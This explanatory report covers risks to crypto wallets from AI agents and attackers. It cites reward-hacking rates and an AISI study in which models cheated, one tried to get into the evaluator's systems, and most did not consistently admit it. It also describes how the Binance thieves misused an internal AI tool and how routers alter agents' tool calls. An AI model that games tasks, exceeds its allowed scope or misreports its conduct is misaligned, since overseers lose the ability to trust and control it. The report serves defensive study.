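Gray Swan, an AI security company, measures reward hacking more systematically in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. Reward hacking means getting a good score through a loophole without really doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 per cent. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had 4.1 per cent. Grok 4.7 had 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had 62.8 per cent, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

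Gray Swan says the rate should be very close to zero, because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. At 0.8 per cent, a model would cheat about eight times in 1,000 such situations. The score doesn't measure how often the model would make unauthorised payments. An ordinary payment may offer no tempting shortcut, and a model that games a coding test might still leave other people's wallets alone. The score also doesn't measure how often a model would leak a key or misread a balance, so it would have been little help to the owners of Owockibot and Lobstar Wilde in judging their risks. It also leaves out the amount at stake, which matters as much as the frequency for a wallet.

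Rates also vary with the test. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 11 per cent, nearly three times its rate on Gray Swan's test. That was still the lowest rate on CheatBench, and the next model's was 39 per cent, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. The choice of model clearly matters, but a wallet's owner can't use either of Claude's rates to predict how often trouble will occur.

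Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied whether models admit to breaking the rules. It gave them hacking exercises with a defined scope and used another language model to search the records for forbidden actions. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model analysed tried to cheat at least some of the time. In one exercise, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. Like the model on Sepolia, it had no legitimate way to finish its task.

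When AISI asked the models about their conduct, they didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. In some cases, a model considered in its reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then went ahead anyway.

An owner therefore needs records that the agent didn't write. The blockchain is one such record, and it shows every payment from the owner's wallet, whatever the agent reports. It would have exposed Lobstar Wilde's gift at once. It would have been less useful in the OpenAI case, because the fees came from a stranger's account, so the owner would have had to trace who paid to put the new contracts on the network.

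## How have attackers used staff's AI tools to reach wallets?

An AI tool can put a wallet at risk without holding a key or making a payment. On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance after using one of the company's internal AI tools to take over two engineers' computers. Binance's first account of the theft, published on 3 November, is preliminary (Fakti, 2026) and leaves the AI tool's role largely unexplained. Attackers have also passed off malware as AI software, and some run dishonest versions of the services that connect agents to their models.

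### From a laptop to the signing service

In June, an engineer who maintained Binance's wallet systems was looking for a popular AI coding tool when an advert led the engineer to a tampered copy of Homebrew, according to Khaleej Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer before $6.3-billion attack* (2026). Homebrew is a program that installs other software on Apple and Linux computers. Binance's security team noticed, replaced the computer and changed the affected credentials, but the attackers had already learned what the engineer's job was and who else worked on the wallets.

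In September, someone posing as a recruiter contacted a second engineer through a real job-hunting platform. The engineer went through two interviews, met the supposed chief executive of a company that didn't exist, and downloaded a coding assignment onto a work computer. The assignment contained malware that replaced part of a legitimate development tool and connected to the attackers' server. Binance's security software did not detect the malware, according to a statement quoted in ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages*.

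On 20 October, the attackers used the second engineer's computer and the internal AI tool to take control of two more machines, one belonging to the engineer they had targeted in June and the other to a colleague on the wallet team. The Block reports that on one of these machines they found permission to deploy containers. A container is a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run, and an authorised engineer can start one on a company's servers.

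Nine days later, the attackers worked from the colleague's computer, using credentials stolen from the engineer involved in the June events. They started their own container inside Binance's systems, and a script in it reached the signing service.

The service then signed payments that had never gone through the normal withdrawal process. It is unclear why the service's signing policy didn't stop them.

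Money began to leave at 20:05 UTC, and most of it was gone about 20 minutes later. One bitcoin wallet alone sent out $1.47 billion, according to the timeline in Crypto Valley Journal's *Inside the Binance hack* (2026). The attackers had tested their Ethereum contract on small wallets earlier in the day. Greig's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026) reports that the FBI and the US Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group. North Korea rejects the accusation.

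### Why pausing withdrawals did not end the theft

On Ethereum, the attackers used EIP-7702, a feature adopted in May 2025, so that they could keep spending without further requests to the signing service. An ordinary account normally sends funds only when its key signs that particular transaction. Under EIP-7702, the key can instead sign an authorisation that names a smart contract, and the account will then run that contract's code as its own. This has legitimate uses, such as combining several operations into one transaction.

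The signature covers the blockchain's identifier, the contract's address and the account's nonce, a counter that stops anyone from using the same authorisation twice. It doesn't cover a recipient or an amount, because the contract's code sets those. If that code lets an outsider move everything, one signature is enough for the outsider to take the account's whole balance and whatever arrives later.

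The attackers' contract accepted commands only from their own wallet. They wanted to attach it to a hot wallet known as Binance 14, but an authorisation works only if its nonce matches the account's current nonce, and Binance 14's nonce kept rising as it sent payments to customers. So the attackers submitted 50 authorisations with consecutive nonces, all signed with Binance 14's key, and one matched. At 20:24 UTC, a single transaction took 167,464 ether and 63 other tokens, together worth about $2.5 billion.

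An EIP-7702 authorisation stays in force until the account's key signs another. Binance paused withdrawals, but this didn't stop the attackers' contract, which didn't depend on Binance's own systems. The attackers kept taking new deposits as they reached Binance 14, including at 20:41, 21:04, 22:39 and 23:56. Binance revoked the authorisation at 00:10, almost four hours after the attackers submitted it.

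Tech Trenches, a software engineering blog, attributes the delay partly to the wallet's design, in which several parties had to sign together and no single key could quickly cancel the authorisation. That can't be the whole explanation, because the attackers had obtained 50 signatures for the same wallet. Binance may have been unable to sign anything safely until it could trust its signing system again.

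Protos' *How the Binance hack happened on-chain on Ethereum* describes EIP-7702 as mainly a convenience for the attackers, since they could already sign with Binance 14's key. They used ordinary transfers to empty another Ethereum wallet, Binance 16, and wallets on the other blockchains.

The losses on Ethereum give a rough idea of what the delay cost. Of the $3.79 billion lost, about $2.5 billion went in the first sweep and $174 million in ordinary transfers from Binance 16. The attackers also used Binance 14 to make another wallet release about $823 million. That leaves roughly $300 million for the later sweeps and everything else. A quicker revocation would have saved only a small share of the total, unless the $823 million left late in the evening.

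EIP-7702 also doesn't explain all the losses after the first 20 minutes. Starting at about 23:05, Binance's wallets on the Avalanche and Polygon blockchains lost some $38 million through ordinary signed transfers. The attackers either could still use the signing service then or had collected the signatures earlier.

The signing service could have refused to sign the authorisations. According to Crypto Valley Journal, TRM Labs now advises exchanges to reject any EIP-7702 authorisation they aren't expecting, and to treat a request for many authorisations across a range of nonces as a sign of a break-in.

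Individual owners face the same danger. Beosin's *2026 H1 Global Web3 Security Report* (2026) counts phishing for EIP-7702 signatures among the most serious risks to wallets in the first half of the year. Such a request may not alarm an owner, because the authorisation doesn't contain an amount.

### What did the AI tool do?

Binance has said that the attackers used an internal AI tool to take over the two machines, but it hasn't publicly explained how. The National writes that they gained control of two engineers' wallets, while The Block refers to devices, which fits better with the use of one of the machines on 29 October. ITPro mentions a flaw in the AI tool, but in the statement it quotes, Binance refers only to "compromised internal AI tooling".

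Several explanations would fit these facts. The tool may have been an agent that could run commands on colleagues' computers, in which case anyone using the second engineer's account could have told it to run them. The attackers may have used prompt injection, the only one of these explanations that requires a language model to have been fooled. Or they may have altered the tool so that it delivered malware to its other users. The word "compromised" slightly favours this last explanation, though companies use it loosely.

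Binance has not named the coding tool that the engineer wanted in June or the search engine that led to the tampered download. It is keeping some of its new security measures private, and no outside firm has reviewed the incident yet. Tech Trenches points out that Binance's account doesn't show how the June break-in contributed to the one in October. The attackers could have used the wallet team's names and roles to choose whose computers to target, but this is an inference.

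Some early commentary gave the impression that AI had nothing to do with the theft, but it came before Binance's report and addressed whether the thieves had used AI to carry out the attack. On 30 October, four days before the report, The National said there was no evidence that AI had been used, and Goncalo Magalhaes, head of security at the firm Immunefi, agreed. Binance had at first pointed to a single engineer's laptop. The commentators may have been right that the thieves didn't use AI to carry out the attack, because thieves can misuse a victim's AI tool without having any AI of their own.

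Tech Trenches blames the access Binance had given the tool, which it calls "a tool with too much reach", rather than the model inside it. Most of the other failures were ordinary. An engineer installed software found through a search, another ran a stranger's code on a work computer, a laptop had permission to deploy containers, and a new container could reach the signing service. Binance might have stopped the attack at any of these points without improving a language model. It has since rebuilt its internal AI tools and their access controls.

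The blog compares the theft with an April incident at Vercel, a website hosting company. Attackers had compromised Context.ai, an outside AI tool, and used the access a Vercel employee had granted it to get into the employee's account. However, the blog describes its view as based on a handful of cases.

Until Binance explains what happened, nobody outside the investigation can rule out that the model was misled. The blog is also a little too dismissive in calling excessive access an old problem with a new label. An AI assistant is more useful to an engineer when it can read and change more systems, so companies have a reason to give it access they would refuse an ordinary search tool. But the blog is right about the remedy. A tool that could act only on its user's computer would have been little help in getting from one engineer's machine to two others, whatever its model did.

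### Malware sold as AI

The Binance engineer found the tampered software while looking for an AI tool, and other attackers have used the same bait on people who keep their own wallets. *Fake AI trading agent steals crypto wallet passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a campaign that HP detected between April and June 2026. A website offered an agent that would trade crypto around the clock. The file called "Trading Agent" was a renamed but harmless Microsoft program. Windows trusted it because Microsoft had signed it, and it then loaded a malicious file from the same folder.

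The malware looked for seven wallets that run as browser extensions, including MetaMask, Coinbase Wallet and Phantom. If it found one, it closed the browser and replaced the extension with a fake copy. The next time the owner typed the wallet's password, the copy sent it to the attackers, who could then spend the money.

The permissions on the owner's computer failed here, because they let a newly downloaded program replace a wallet's files. A familiar unlock screen therefore didn't prove that the wallet was genuine. HP recommends keeping wallet passwords out of agent apps that the user can't verify.

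### Routers between an agent and its model

An attacker can make even a genuine AI tool dangerous by interfering with its connection to the model. Many agents reach their model through a router, a service that relays requests to one or more AI companies. Routers let developers use many models with one account, often at a lower price, or use a model in a country where the AI company doesn't sell directly.

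An agent sends the model its conversation so far, and the model may reply with a tool call, a structured instruction such as a command to run or a payment to make. The agent's software then carries it out. The agent's encrypted connection ends at the router, which opens a second one to the AI company, so the router can read everything that passes through it. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that routers are designed to work this way. A dishonest router can therefore copy what it reads or change the tool call before it reaches the agent. A coding agent would run the changed command with the developer's permissions.

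A signature on a blockchain payment reveals any change to it, but *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) found no major AI company that signs its models' tool calls. An agent therefore can't tell whether an instruction really came from the model.

Liu and colleagues tested whether routers abuse this position. They bought access to 28 routers from sellers on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public online communities. They opened an account with each, ran a coding agent through it in an isolated environment, and executed every tool call that came back. They also exposed the routers to bait, including Amazon cloud credentials whose later use they could detect and the private key of an Ethereum wallet. Crosley (2026) sets out the results in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*:

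| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a tool call to the attacker's command or software package | 1 | 8 |
| Made such changes only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted Amazon credential | 0 | 17 |
| Took ether with a planted key | 0 | 1 |

The planted wallet held less than $50. Chaofan Shou, who co-wrote the paper, also wrote in an X post, which Frances quotes, that a router had drained $500,000 from a client's wallet. This claim is separate from the measured theft, and the post gives no details that would let anyone check it.

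Nine of the 428 routers, about 2 per cent, altered tool calls. This is a minimum, because some malicious routers leave tool calls unchanged during tests. One waited for 50 requests before changing anything. Another made changes only when the agent was running commands without asking for approval, and only on projects written in the programming languages Rust or Go.

However, the sample came from the cheap end of the market. Most of the routers were from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the study left out services sold to large companies, so the 2 per cent figure isn't an estimate of the risk with an established cloud provider. Finding one bad router among 28 paid ones also doesn't show whether paying makes any difference to the risk.

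An honest router can also pass requests on to a dishonest one. The developer chooses only the first router, and a reseller may send the traffic through several more. To test this, the researchers set up poorly protected routers as decoys and waited for others to use them. Traffic from 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, passed through the decoys and exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running commands without human approval, so a dishonest operator could have changed a command and had it run immediately.

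The most direct danger to a wallet is that a router copies a private key that has entered the model's context. The owner would see nothing unusual until the money was gone. Even if separate signing software holds the key, a router could change the recipient in a payment request, and the software would receive a valid instruction to pay the wrong person. The study counted altered commands and software packages, so it doesn't show how often routers change payment recipients.

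Routers can also affect wallets through wallet developers. Coding agents edit files and install packages, and *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) points out that a router can therefore change a project's code as well as the text a developer reads. If the project is a wallet, the altered code could keep doing harm long after the developer stops using the router.

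Liu and colleagues tested some defences with simulated attacks. A filter that allowed downloads only from approved sites, and only of approved packages, blocked all 1,000 malicious samples and wrongly stopped 1 per cent of harmless commands. But an attacker who knew about the filter got past it every time, for instance by placing the malicious file on an approved site. A program that looked for suspicious tool calls caught 89 per cent of the simple attacks but only about half of the disguised ones.

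The researchers want AI companies to sign each tool call so that the agent could detect any change, such as a swapped payment address, if it checked the signature before acting. Signing wouldn't stop a router from copying secrets, because the router reads the request before the model answers. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes running routers inside protected hardware that can prove which program it is running. That could also prevent copying, if the program itself is sound.

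A company can avoid strangers' routers by connecting directly to the AI provider or by running its own router. That router still needs protection, since it holds the credentials for every model the company uses. LiteLLM, an open-source router that many teams run, had a flaw that let any logged-in user make it send those credentials wherever the user chose. Its developers began releasing fixes in August 2026, according to Crosley, but each company has to install them itself.

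## Can automated monitoring stop a theft in time?

A monitor can prevent a theft only if it checks the payment before the signing service signs it and can block it. Many monitors can only raise an alarm, which may come too late because a finalised payment is hard to undo. Even a monitor that can block payments has to pick out a few thefts from a huge number of legitimate payments, and thieves can adjust their payments to look legitimate.

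### Four ways to check a payment

The simplest monitor compares the recipient with a blocklist, a list of addresses that investigators have linked to crime. An exchange can do this before signing and refuse the payment. Binance added 36,000 addresses to its blocklist in its 2025 financial year, according to Binance Research (2026). A blocklist stops few honest payments, but it can't stop the first payment to a new address, which anyone can create for free. Blocklists are more useful after a theft, when the thieves try to cash out. CBS News' *Binance customers withdraw more than $4.6 billion after crypto heist* reports that the FBI urged companies to block transactions involving addresses used by the Binance thieves. Thieves respond by moving the money quickly. Beosin (2026) describes phishing gangs that split stolen funds across dozens of addresses within minutes.

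Other monitors use a model trained on the transaction graph, the network of who has paid whom. Training requires examples already labelled as fraudulent or honest. *UniDetect* (2026), a detector designed to work across several blockchains, took its Ethereum labels from public lists such as CryptoScamDB. Many monitors use a graph neural network, which scores an account using its own payments and those of the accounts around it. It can therefore flag an address that isn't on any blocklist, but only once the address has some transaction history.

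The extra complexity of graph neural networks may not help. *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (2026) re-examined a widely used set of bitcoin transactions on which they had seemed to beat older methods. The older methods did better once the test kept information about later transactions out of training. This stricter test is more relevant to an exchange, which has to judge payments without knowing the future. Another option is to examine a contract's code, which requires no payment history. *PhishingHook* (2025) used this approach to classify Ethereum contracts as phishing or honest with about 90 per cent accuracy.

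An anomaly score measures how far a payment departs from an account's usual behaviour. Calculating it requires private data, such as the customer's device, login location and normal payment size. Binance uses these scores to hold withdrawals. It also analyses messages between customers who trade directly with each other, because the payments in a scam can look normal. Anomaly scores can also flag honest customers who do something unusual, such as moving their savings to buy a house.

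Simulation needs no past examples of theft, but it needs the complete transaction and accurate ledger data. A wallet can simulate a payment before signing and refuse it if the result is wrong, but the danger may not appear in a list of balance changes. The Binance attackers, for example, submitted their EIP-7702 authorisations more than three minutes before they used them to empty a hot wallet, according to Crypto Valley Journal. A simulation of the first transaction would have shown no money leaving the wallet.

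All of these checks can block a payment if the exchange runs them before signing. A firm that watches only the public ledger sees transactions after someone has signed them, so it can only warn others. Whether a warning helps depends largely on which assets the thieves took. The Block's *Binance* (2026) reports that other companies froze about half of the money stolen from Binance, much of it in dollar tokens. After the Bitget theft, issuers froze only about $318,000 of $388 million, because most of the stolen money was in ether and XRP.

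### Ten thefts in a million withdrawals

Suppose an exchange processes 1,000,000 withdrawals, of which 10 are thefts. Its monitor catches 99 per cent of thefts (its recall) and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of honest withdrawals. On average it catches 9.9 thefts and raises about 5,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 500 is real, a precision of about 0.2 per cent. If an employee needs ten minutes to check each alarm, checking them all would take about 835 hours.

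More generally, if *p* is the share of withdrawals that are thefts, *r* is the recall and *f* is the share of honest withdrawals that the monitor flags, then

precision = *pr* ÷ (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When thefts are this rare, catching a larger share of them hardly changes the share of alarms that are real. For half of its alarms to be real, the monitor would have to flag only about one in 100,000 honest withdrawals. It now flags about 500 times as many.

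Most monitors score each payment, and the exchange holds any payment that scores above a threshold it chooses. The middle row below shows the monitor just described, and the other two rows use invented figures to show the effect of moving the threshold.

| Threshold | Thefts caught, out of 10 | Honest withdrawals delayed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 7 | 500 | 1.4% |
| Middle | 9.9 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
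| Low | 9.99 | 50,000 | 0.02% |

Lowering the threshold from middle to low catches an extra 0.09 thefts and delays another 45,000 customers, which is 500,000 delays for each additional theft caught. Lowering it from high to middle causes only about 1,550 delays per additional theft caught. Whether even that is worthwhile depends on the size of the withdrawals. If an alarm has a 0.2 per cent chance of being real, holding a $100 withdrawal saves 20 cents on average, while holding a $1 billion withdrawal saves $2 million. An exchange can sensibly hold very large withdrawals on weak evidence and let most small ones through.

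Published results can make detectors look more precise than they would be at an exchange, because research datasets contain far more fraud. *Evaluating the Vulnerability of ML-Based Ethereum Phishing Detectors to Single-Feature Adversarial Perturbations* (Alghuried, Alkinoon and colleagues, 2025) uses two datasets, and in one of them 32 per cent of transactions (7,483 of 23,472) were phishing. The monitor in the example would be 99 per cent precise on that dataset, but only 68 to 79 per cent precise on *UniDetect*'s three datasets, where fraud makes up 1.06 to 1.87 per cent. Researchers need many examples of fraud to train a model, so this isn't a fault in their work, but a buyer should ask how common fraud was in the test data.

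The share of fraud also varies greatly between kinds of transaction. *Dissecting Payload-based Transaction Phishing on Ethereum* (2024) examined two ways an owner can let someone else spend tokens. It identified about 5 per cent of "approve" transactions as phishing, but 46 per cent of "permit" transactions, which rely on a signed message from the owner. On those figures, a wallet without any machine learning that warned about every "permit" request would be right almost half the time.

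### How thieves can evade a detector

Alghuried and colleagues tested whether three standard kinds of classifier still labelled a transaction correctly after a small change to one of its properties, such as its time, amount, sender or recipient. They call the results alarming, though some classifiers withstood the changes better than others. Training on altered examples and choosing the input data more carefully both made the classifiers more robust.

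Some of these changes would be useless to a real thief. The researchers replaced recipients with random addresses from the dataset, but a thief gains nothing by sending money to a stranger. A thief can, however, wait a day, change the amount or use a new address of their own.

*The Feature-Space Illusion* (Frankart, Simonetto and Cordy, 2026) reports a more realistic test of seven graph neural network designs for detecting fraud, using 633,244 real Ethereum transactions. Nobody can edit the history on a blockchain, so the simulated attacker could change a detector's score only by adding valid transactions and paying for them. Against one design, GATv2, the attack succeeded 78.4 per cent of the time with only two or three added transactions, at a negligible cost compared with the proceeds of fraud. Another, GraphSAGE, resisted 85.2 per cent of attacks and also detected ordinary fraud well.

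GATv2 learns how much weight to give each neighbouring account, so adding a few well-chosen ones may change the score a great deal. GraphSAGE combines information from a sample of neighbours, which the researchers think makes it more stable. Retraining on examples of the attack improved robustness by up to 53.6 per cent in designs that learn how to combine information about neighbours, but it made designs that use sampling worse. An exchange would therefore have to test its own model again after retraining.

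The attacks relied on knowing how each change would affect the model's score, which a thief outside the exchange usually wouldn't know. Attacks built for one model design also tended to work less well on others. Keeping the models secret and combining different designs should therefore help, although a patient thief could learn something about them by making small withdrawals and seeing which ones the exchange puts on hold.

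Checking the whole network for odd patterns may not expose such an attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Multigraph Neural Networks* describes attacks that substantially reduced a money-laundering detector's accuracy while preserving overall patterns, such as how often money returns to its sender through a short chain of accounts. The paper tested these attacks on synthetic data that did not come from a blockchain.

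### Lookalike addresses and outdated simulations

In some thefts, the owner personally requests the payment to the thief's address. An Ethereum address has 40 characters after its prefix, each with 16 possible values, and many wallets display only the first and last few. A thief can generate addresses until one matches the visible characters of an address that the owner often pays. Matching eight characters takes about 16<sup>8</sup>, or 4.3 billion, attempts on average, which is feasible on ordinary hardware. The thief then sends the owner a tiny payment from the lookalike address so that the address appears in the wallet's history, where the owner may later copy it by mistake.

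A blocklist is unlikely to contain a newly created address, and a simulation will correctly show the money going where the owner asked. The payment may also look normal if the amount and day are the usual ones. A basic program can solve most of the problem by comparing the whole address with those of earlier recipients and warning when only the ends match. An AI agent that looks up a supplier in the wallet's history could copy the lookalike address, just as a person could, so it should take addresses from a separate list that outsiders can't add to.

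A simulation can also be out of date by the time the transaction executes. The gap may be seconds for an ordinary wallet, or days for a multisig whose members sign at different times. Meanwhile, prices can move, and whoever controls a contract may be able to change its settings, so that a token swap that looked fair in the simulation returns almost nothing. Simulating again just before signing shortens the gap but doesn't eliminate it. A condition inside the transaction is safer, because the network checks it during execution. For example, a trader can specify the smallest acceptable return, and the trade fails if it would return less.

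Beosin also warns about attackers who tamper with the servers that supply wallets with ledger data, or trick users into connecting to fake ones. The wallet may then show false balances and a false simulation that makes a transaction look safe. Comparing data from servers run by different companies makes this attack harder, provided the comparison software is sound.

### What Bybit's signers approved

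On 21 February 2025, Bybit was preparing what looked like a routine transfer from its cold wallet, a multisig that required at least three signatures. Its signers used the website of Safe{Wallet}, a widely used multisig service. *Cyber Heist*, by Yaffe-Bellany and Volz, reports that Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, was one of them. Attackers had tampered with the site's code through a Safe developer's computer. The signers approved a transaction that gave the attackers control of the wallet, and the attackers took 401,347 ether and other assets.

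NCC Group reconstructed the difference between the transfer that the site probably displayed and the operation that the signers' devices received.

| | Transfer displayed | Operation signed |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | The intended recipient | The attackers' contract |
| Type of operation | Ordinary call | Delegated call, which runs another contract's code with the wallet's own authority |
| Effect | Moves assets as intended | Moves no ether or tokens, but changes which program controls the wallet |

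The attackers' contract had a function called "transfer", so the operation looked like an ordinary token payment. But the function replaced the address the wallet stored for its own program with the address of the attackers' program. The wallet then ran that program, which let the attackers take everything.

Bybit's signers had some chance of noticing the theft. NCC Group shows that certain hardware wallets can display the type of operation and the destination, though the most important part would still have appeared as an unreadable string. It is unclear which devices Bybit used. A delegated call would not have proved a theft either, because Bybit had made a legitimate one in January.

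An independent check would have had to run on a computer that didn't rely on Safe's website and decode the exact data awaiting signature. It would have shown an unfamiliar contract, a delegated call and an amount of zero. A simulation would have shown no assets leaving the wallet, so a monitor that looked only for large outflows would have approved the transaction. But a comparison with the intended transfer would have failed immediately, because the expected money didn't move. A more detailed simulation would also have shown a change to the program controlling the wallet.

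Automated transaction checks don't have to use AI. NCC Group suggests that an internal service checking transactions against fixed policies might have prevented the Bybit theft, and Bybit could have used one to refuse delegated calls to unfamiliar contracts. The check had to come before the last signature, because after that anyone could submit the transaction, as the attackers did. Safe has since added a check that rejects a proposed transaction if its signature doesn't match its contents.

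### What Binance's monitoring claims mean

In April 2026, Binance Research reported that the exchange had more than 100 AI models supporting its fraud controls and had prevented $10.53 billion in user losses from the start of 2025 to March 2026. Six months later, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance's own wallets. The two figures aren't comparable, because the first mostly concerns scams against customers and Binance doesn't explain how it calculated it.

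Binance reports $6.69 billion for the financial year that ended in November 2025 and $1.98 billion for the first quarter of 2026, which together fall $1.86 billion short of the total. Some of the gap must come from December 2025, which neither period covers. But if all of it did, that month would nearly match the whole of the following quarter.

The claim also changed as others repeated it. OECD's *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud*, an AI-generated summary, describes the $10.53 billion as "risky funds", which would not necessarily have become losses. The Block's *Binance says AI security systems prevented $10.5 billion in user losses* (2026) quotes the company as saying that AI powers 57 per cent of its fraud controls, but Binance Research gives that percentage only for decisions about card payments.

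"Losses prevented" is hard to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened without the monitor. Suppose a customer tries three times to send $1,000 to a scammer, and the exchange blocks every attempt. A simple count gives $3,000 in prevented losses, although the customer had only $1,000 to lose. If the customer then pays the scammer through another exchange, the monitor has prevented no loss at all. The count might also include legitimate payments that customers abandon after a false alarm.

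Binance could publish the data needed to calculate precision and recall. It could also run a new monitor silently beside the old one for a few months, then compare which customer-reported thefts each one flagged. Binance says it recovered $12.8 million in 48,000 cases in 2025 after scams had succeeded. That shows its controls missed many scams, but we can't tell from these figures what share they missed.

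Tom's Hardware's *$6 billion Binance heist began with fake job interviews* reports that the funds stolen in October left outside the normal withdrawal process. A model that examines customers' withdrawals can't block payments that never reach it, however accurate it is, so the theft doesn't prove that these controls are useless. Their job was to stop scams and phishing, and Binance says it intercepted 22.9 million such attempts in the first quarter of 2026, which works out at about $86 each.

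Binance also says it stopped 57 other suspected North Korea-linked attacks in 2026, according to The Block. If the October attack was the only one to succeed, Binance stopped 57 of 58, or 98 per cent, and still lost $6.3 billion. Recall counts every attack equally, so it is a poor measure of the money at risk when one successful attack can empty several wallets.

Some monitoring worked on 29 October, but too late. Attackers moved 233.46 million XRP, worth about $296 million, out of five hot wallets in four minutes. Binance received an internal alert about large transfers and began to investigate, according to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026). Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Binance* (2026) says that the security team discovered the breach only after more than $1 billion had gone. About 100 employees joined the response, but they couldn't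 stop the outflow. Outside firms' systems were sending automatic alerts to their own clients, but those alerts couldn't stop transfers from Binance's wallets either.

When the last of the XRP left at 20:09, Binance's wallets still held about 95 per cent of the money it would eventually lose, and the largest transfers were more than ten minutes away. An automatic limit on total outflows could have saved most of the money if it had covered every blockchain and the attackers had been unable to bypass it. The limit would occasionally have interrupted honest withdrawals on a busy day. But five wallets falling to their minimum balances within four minutes is much rarer than one customer making an unusual payment, so such a limit should cause far fewer false alarms than flagging individual payments.

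## What do traditional smart-contract analysers find and miss?

An analyser examines a contract's code, ideally before the contract holds any money, whereas a monitor judges payments one at a time. Analysers existed long before language models could review code. They are good at finding a few well-known programming errors, but most large thefts from DeFi services have exploited other weaknesses. In *Smart Contract and DeFi Security Tools*, Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues (2023) ran five analysers on the contracts involved in 127 real attacks, and the tools detected the cause of only 11.

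### One bug and four methods

Suppose a contract works as a simple bank for ether. When a depositor asks for their money back, the contract does three things:

1. It looks up the depositor's recorded balance.
2. It sends the depositor that amount.
3. It sets the recorded balance to zero.

The last two steps are in the wrong order. On Ethereum, the depositor can be another contract, whose code runs when it receives ether. An attacker deposits 1 ether from such a contract and then requests a withdrawal. When the bank sends the ether in step 2, the attacker's code immediately starts another withdrawal. The bank hasn't reached step 3, so its records still show 1 ether and it pays again. The attacker can repeat this until the bank is almost empty.

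This bug is called reentrancy, and swapping steps 2 and 3 fixes it. In 2016, a thief used it to take 3.6 million ether, then worth about $60 million, from The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract. According to *Where Do Smart Contract Security Analyzers Fall Short?* (Abdelaziz, Alsaghir and Ali, 2026), recovering the money took a controversial change to Ethereum itself.

Pattern-based static analysis searches code for suspicious patterns without running it. Slither, a popular tool, translates the source code into a simpler form and traces how data moves through it. In the bank example, it would report that the contract pays an outside address before it updates a stored balance. The analysis takes seconds, but it may also flag contracts in which the same order is harmless, for instance because only the owner can withdraw.

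Symbolic execution runs a program with symbols instead of actual values. The depositor's balance becomes *x*, and wherever the code branches, the tool records the condition for each branch. A solver then looks for values that meet all the conditions on a given path. In the bank example, one path leads from the payment back into the withdrawal function, and the solver would find that any *x* above zero lets the attacker collect twice. Mythril, which uses this method, can produce the transactions an attacker would send. But a program with 20 independent yes-or-no branches has 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, possible paths, so the tool often has to stop before trying them all.

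A fuzzer runs the contract many times with generated inputs and checks for a forbidden result. To catch the bank's bug, it needs a test depositor that calls back when it receives money, and a rule such as "nobody takes out more than they put in". Fuzzers do worse with code that runs only in rare circumstances, such as code behind a check for one particular 256-bit number, which random inputs would almost never pass. Confuzzius therefore combines fuzzing with some symbolic execution to steer its inputs towards such code.

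In formal verification, a person states a property mathematically, such as that the bank always holds at least as much ether as the total of its recorded balances. A prover then tries to show that the property holds after every possible sequence of calls. The proof fails for the faulty bank, and many provers can show a sequence of calls that breaks the property. Once someone swaps the steps, the proof succeeds and covers every possible input, which fuzzing cannot do.

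Now suppose the bank's owners wanted depositors to wait a week before withdrawing, but the programmer forgot to include the rule. The corrected contract contains no suspicious pattern and no path that pays twice, and it always holds enough ether, so it would be sound for a bank without a waiting period. A fuzzer or prover could find the omission only if someone wrote the waiting period down in a form the tool could check, and a team that left the rule out of the code may also leave it out of that specification.

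*An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing* (Hu, Chan and colleagues, 2026) calls such mistakes business-logic vulnerabilities, in contrast to generic ones like reentrancy that follow recognisable patterns. Finding business-logic vulnerabilities requires understanding what the service is meant to do. Language models can at least guess this from comments and documentation, which is one reason to try them as auditors.

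### Tests on known bugs

Durieux, Ferreira and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Review of Automated Analysis Tools on 47,587 Ethereum Smart Contracts*, ran nine tools on 69 contracts in which people had marked 115 bugs. The tools together found 48 of them, or 42 per cent. Mythril found the most, with 31, and Mythril and Slither together found 42, so the other seven tools added only six. Together, the tools found seven of the eight reentrancy bugs and 19 of the 22 arithmetic errors, but only five of the 19 access-control errors, which let the wrong people use a function.

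These contracts averaged only 55 lines, and some were written just to illustrate a bug. Real services are longer and depend on one another, so the test was probably easier than analysing those services.

The researchers then ran the same tools on 47,518 different contracts from the Ethereum blockchain. At least one tool reported a problem in 44,589 of them, about 94 per cent, although the paper's abstract gives 97. Nobody had checked these contracts by hand, so the share of false alarms is unknown, but it must have been large. The tools also rarely agreed. They flagged 14,747 contracts for reentrancy, but four or more agreed on only 133.

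Another way to judge the alarms is to count how many of the flagged contracts thieves have exploited. Chaliasos and colleagues cite a survey by Perez and Livshits, which found that only about 2 per cent of 23,000 contracts reported as vulnerable in earlier research had been exploited. Some of the rest may be vulnerable but hold too little money to interest a thief.

### Tests on real thefts

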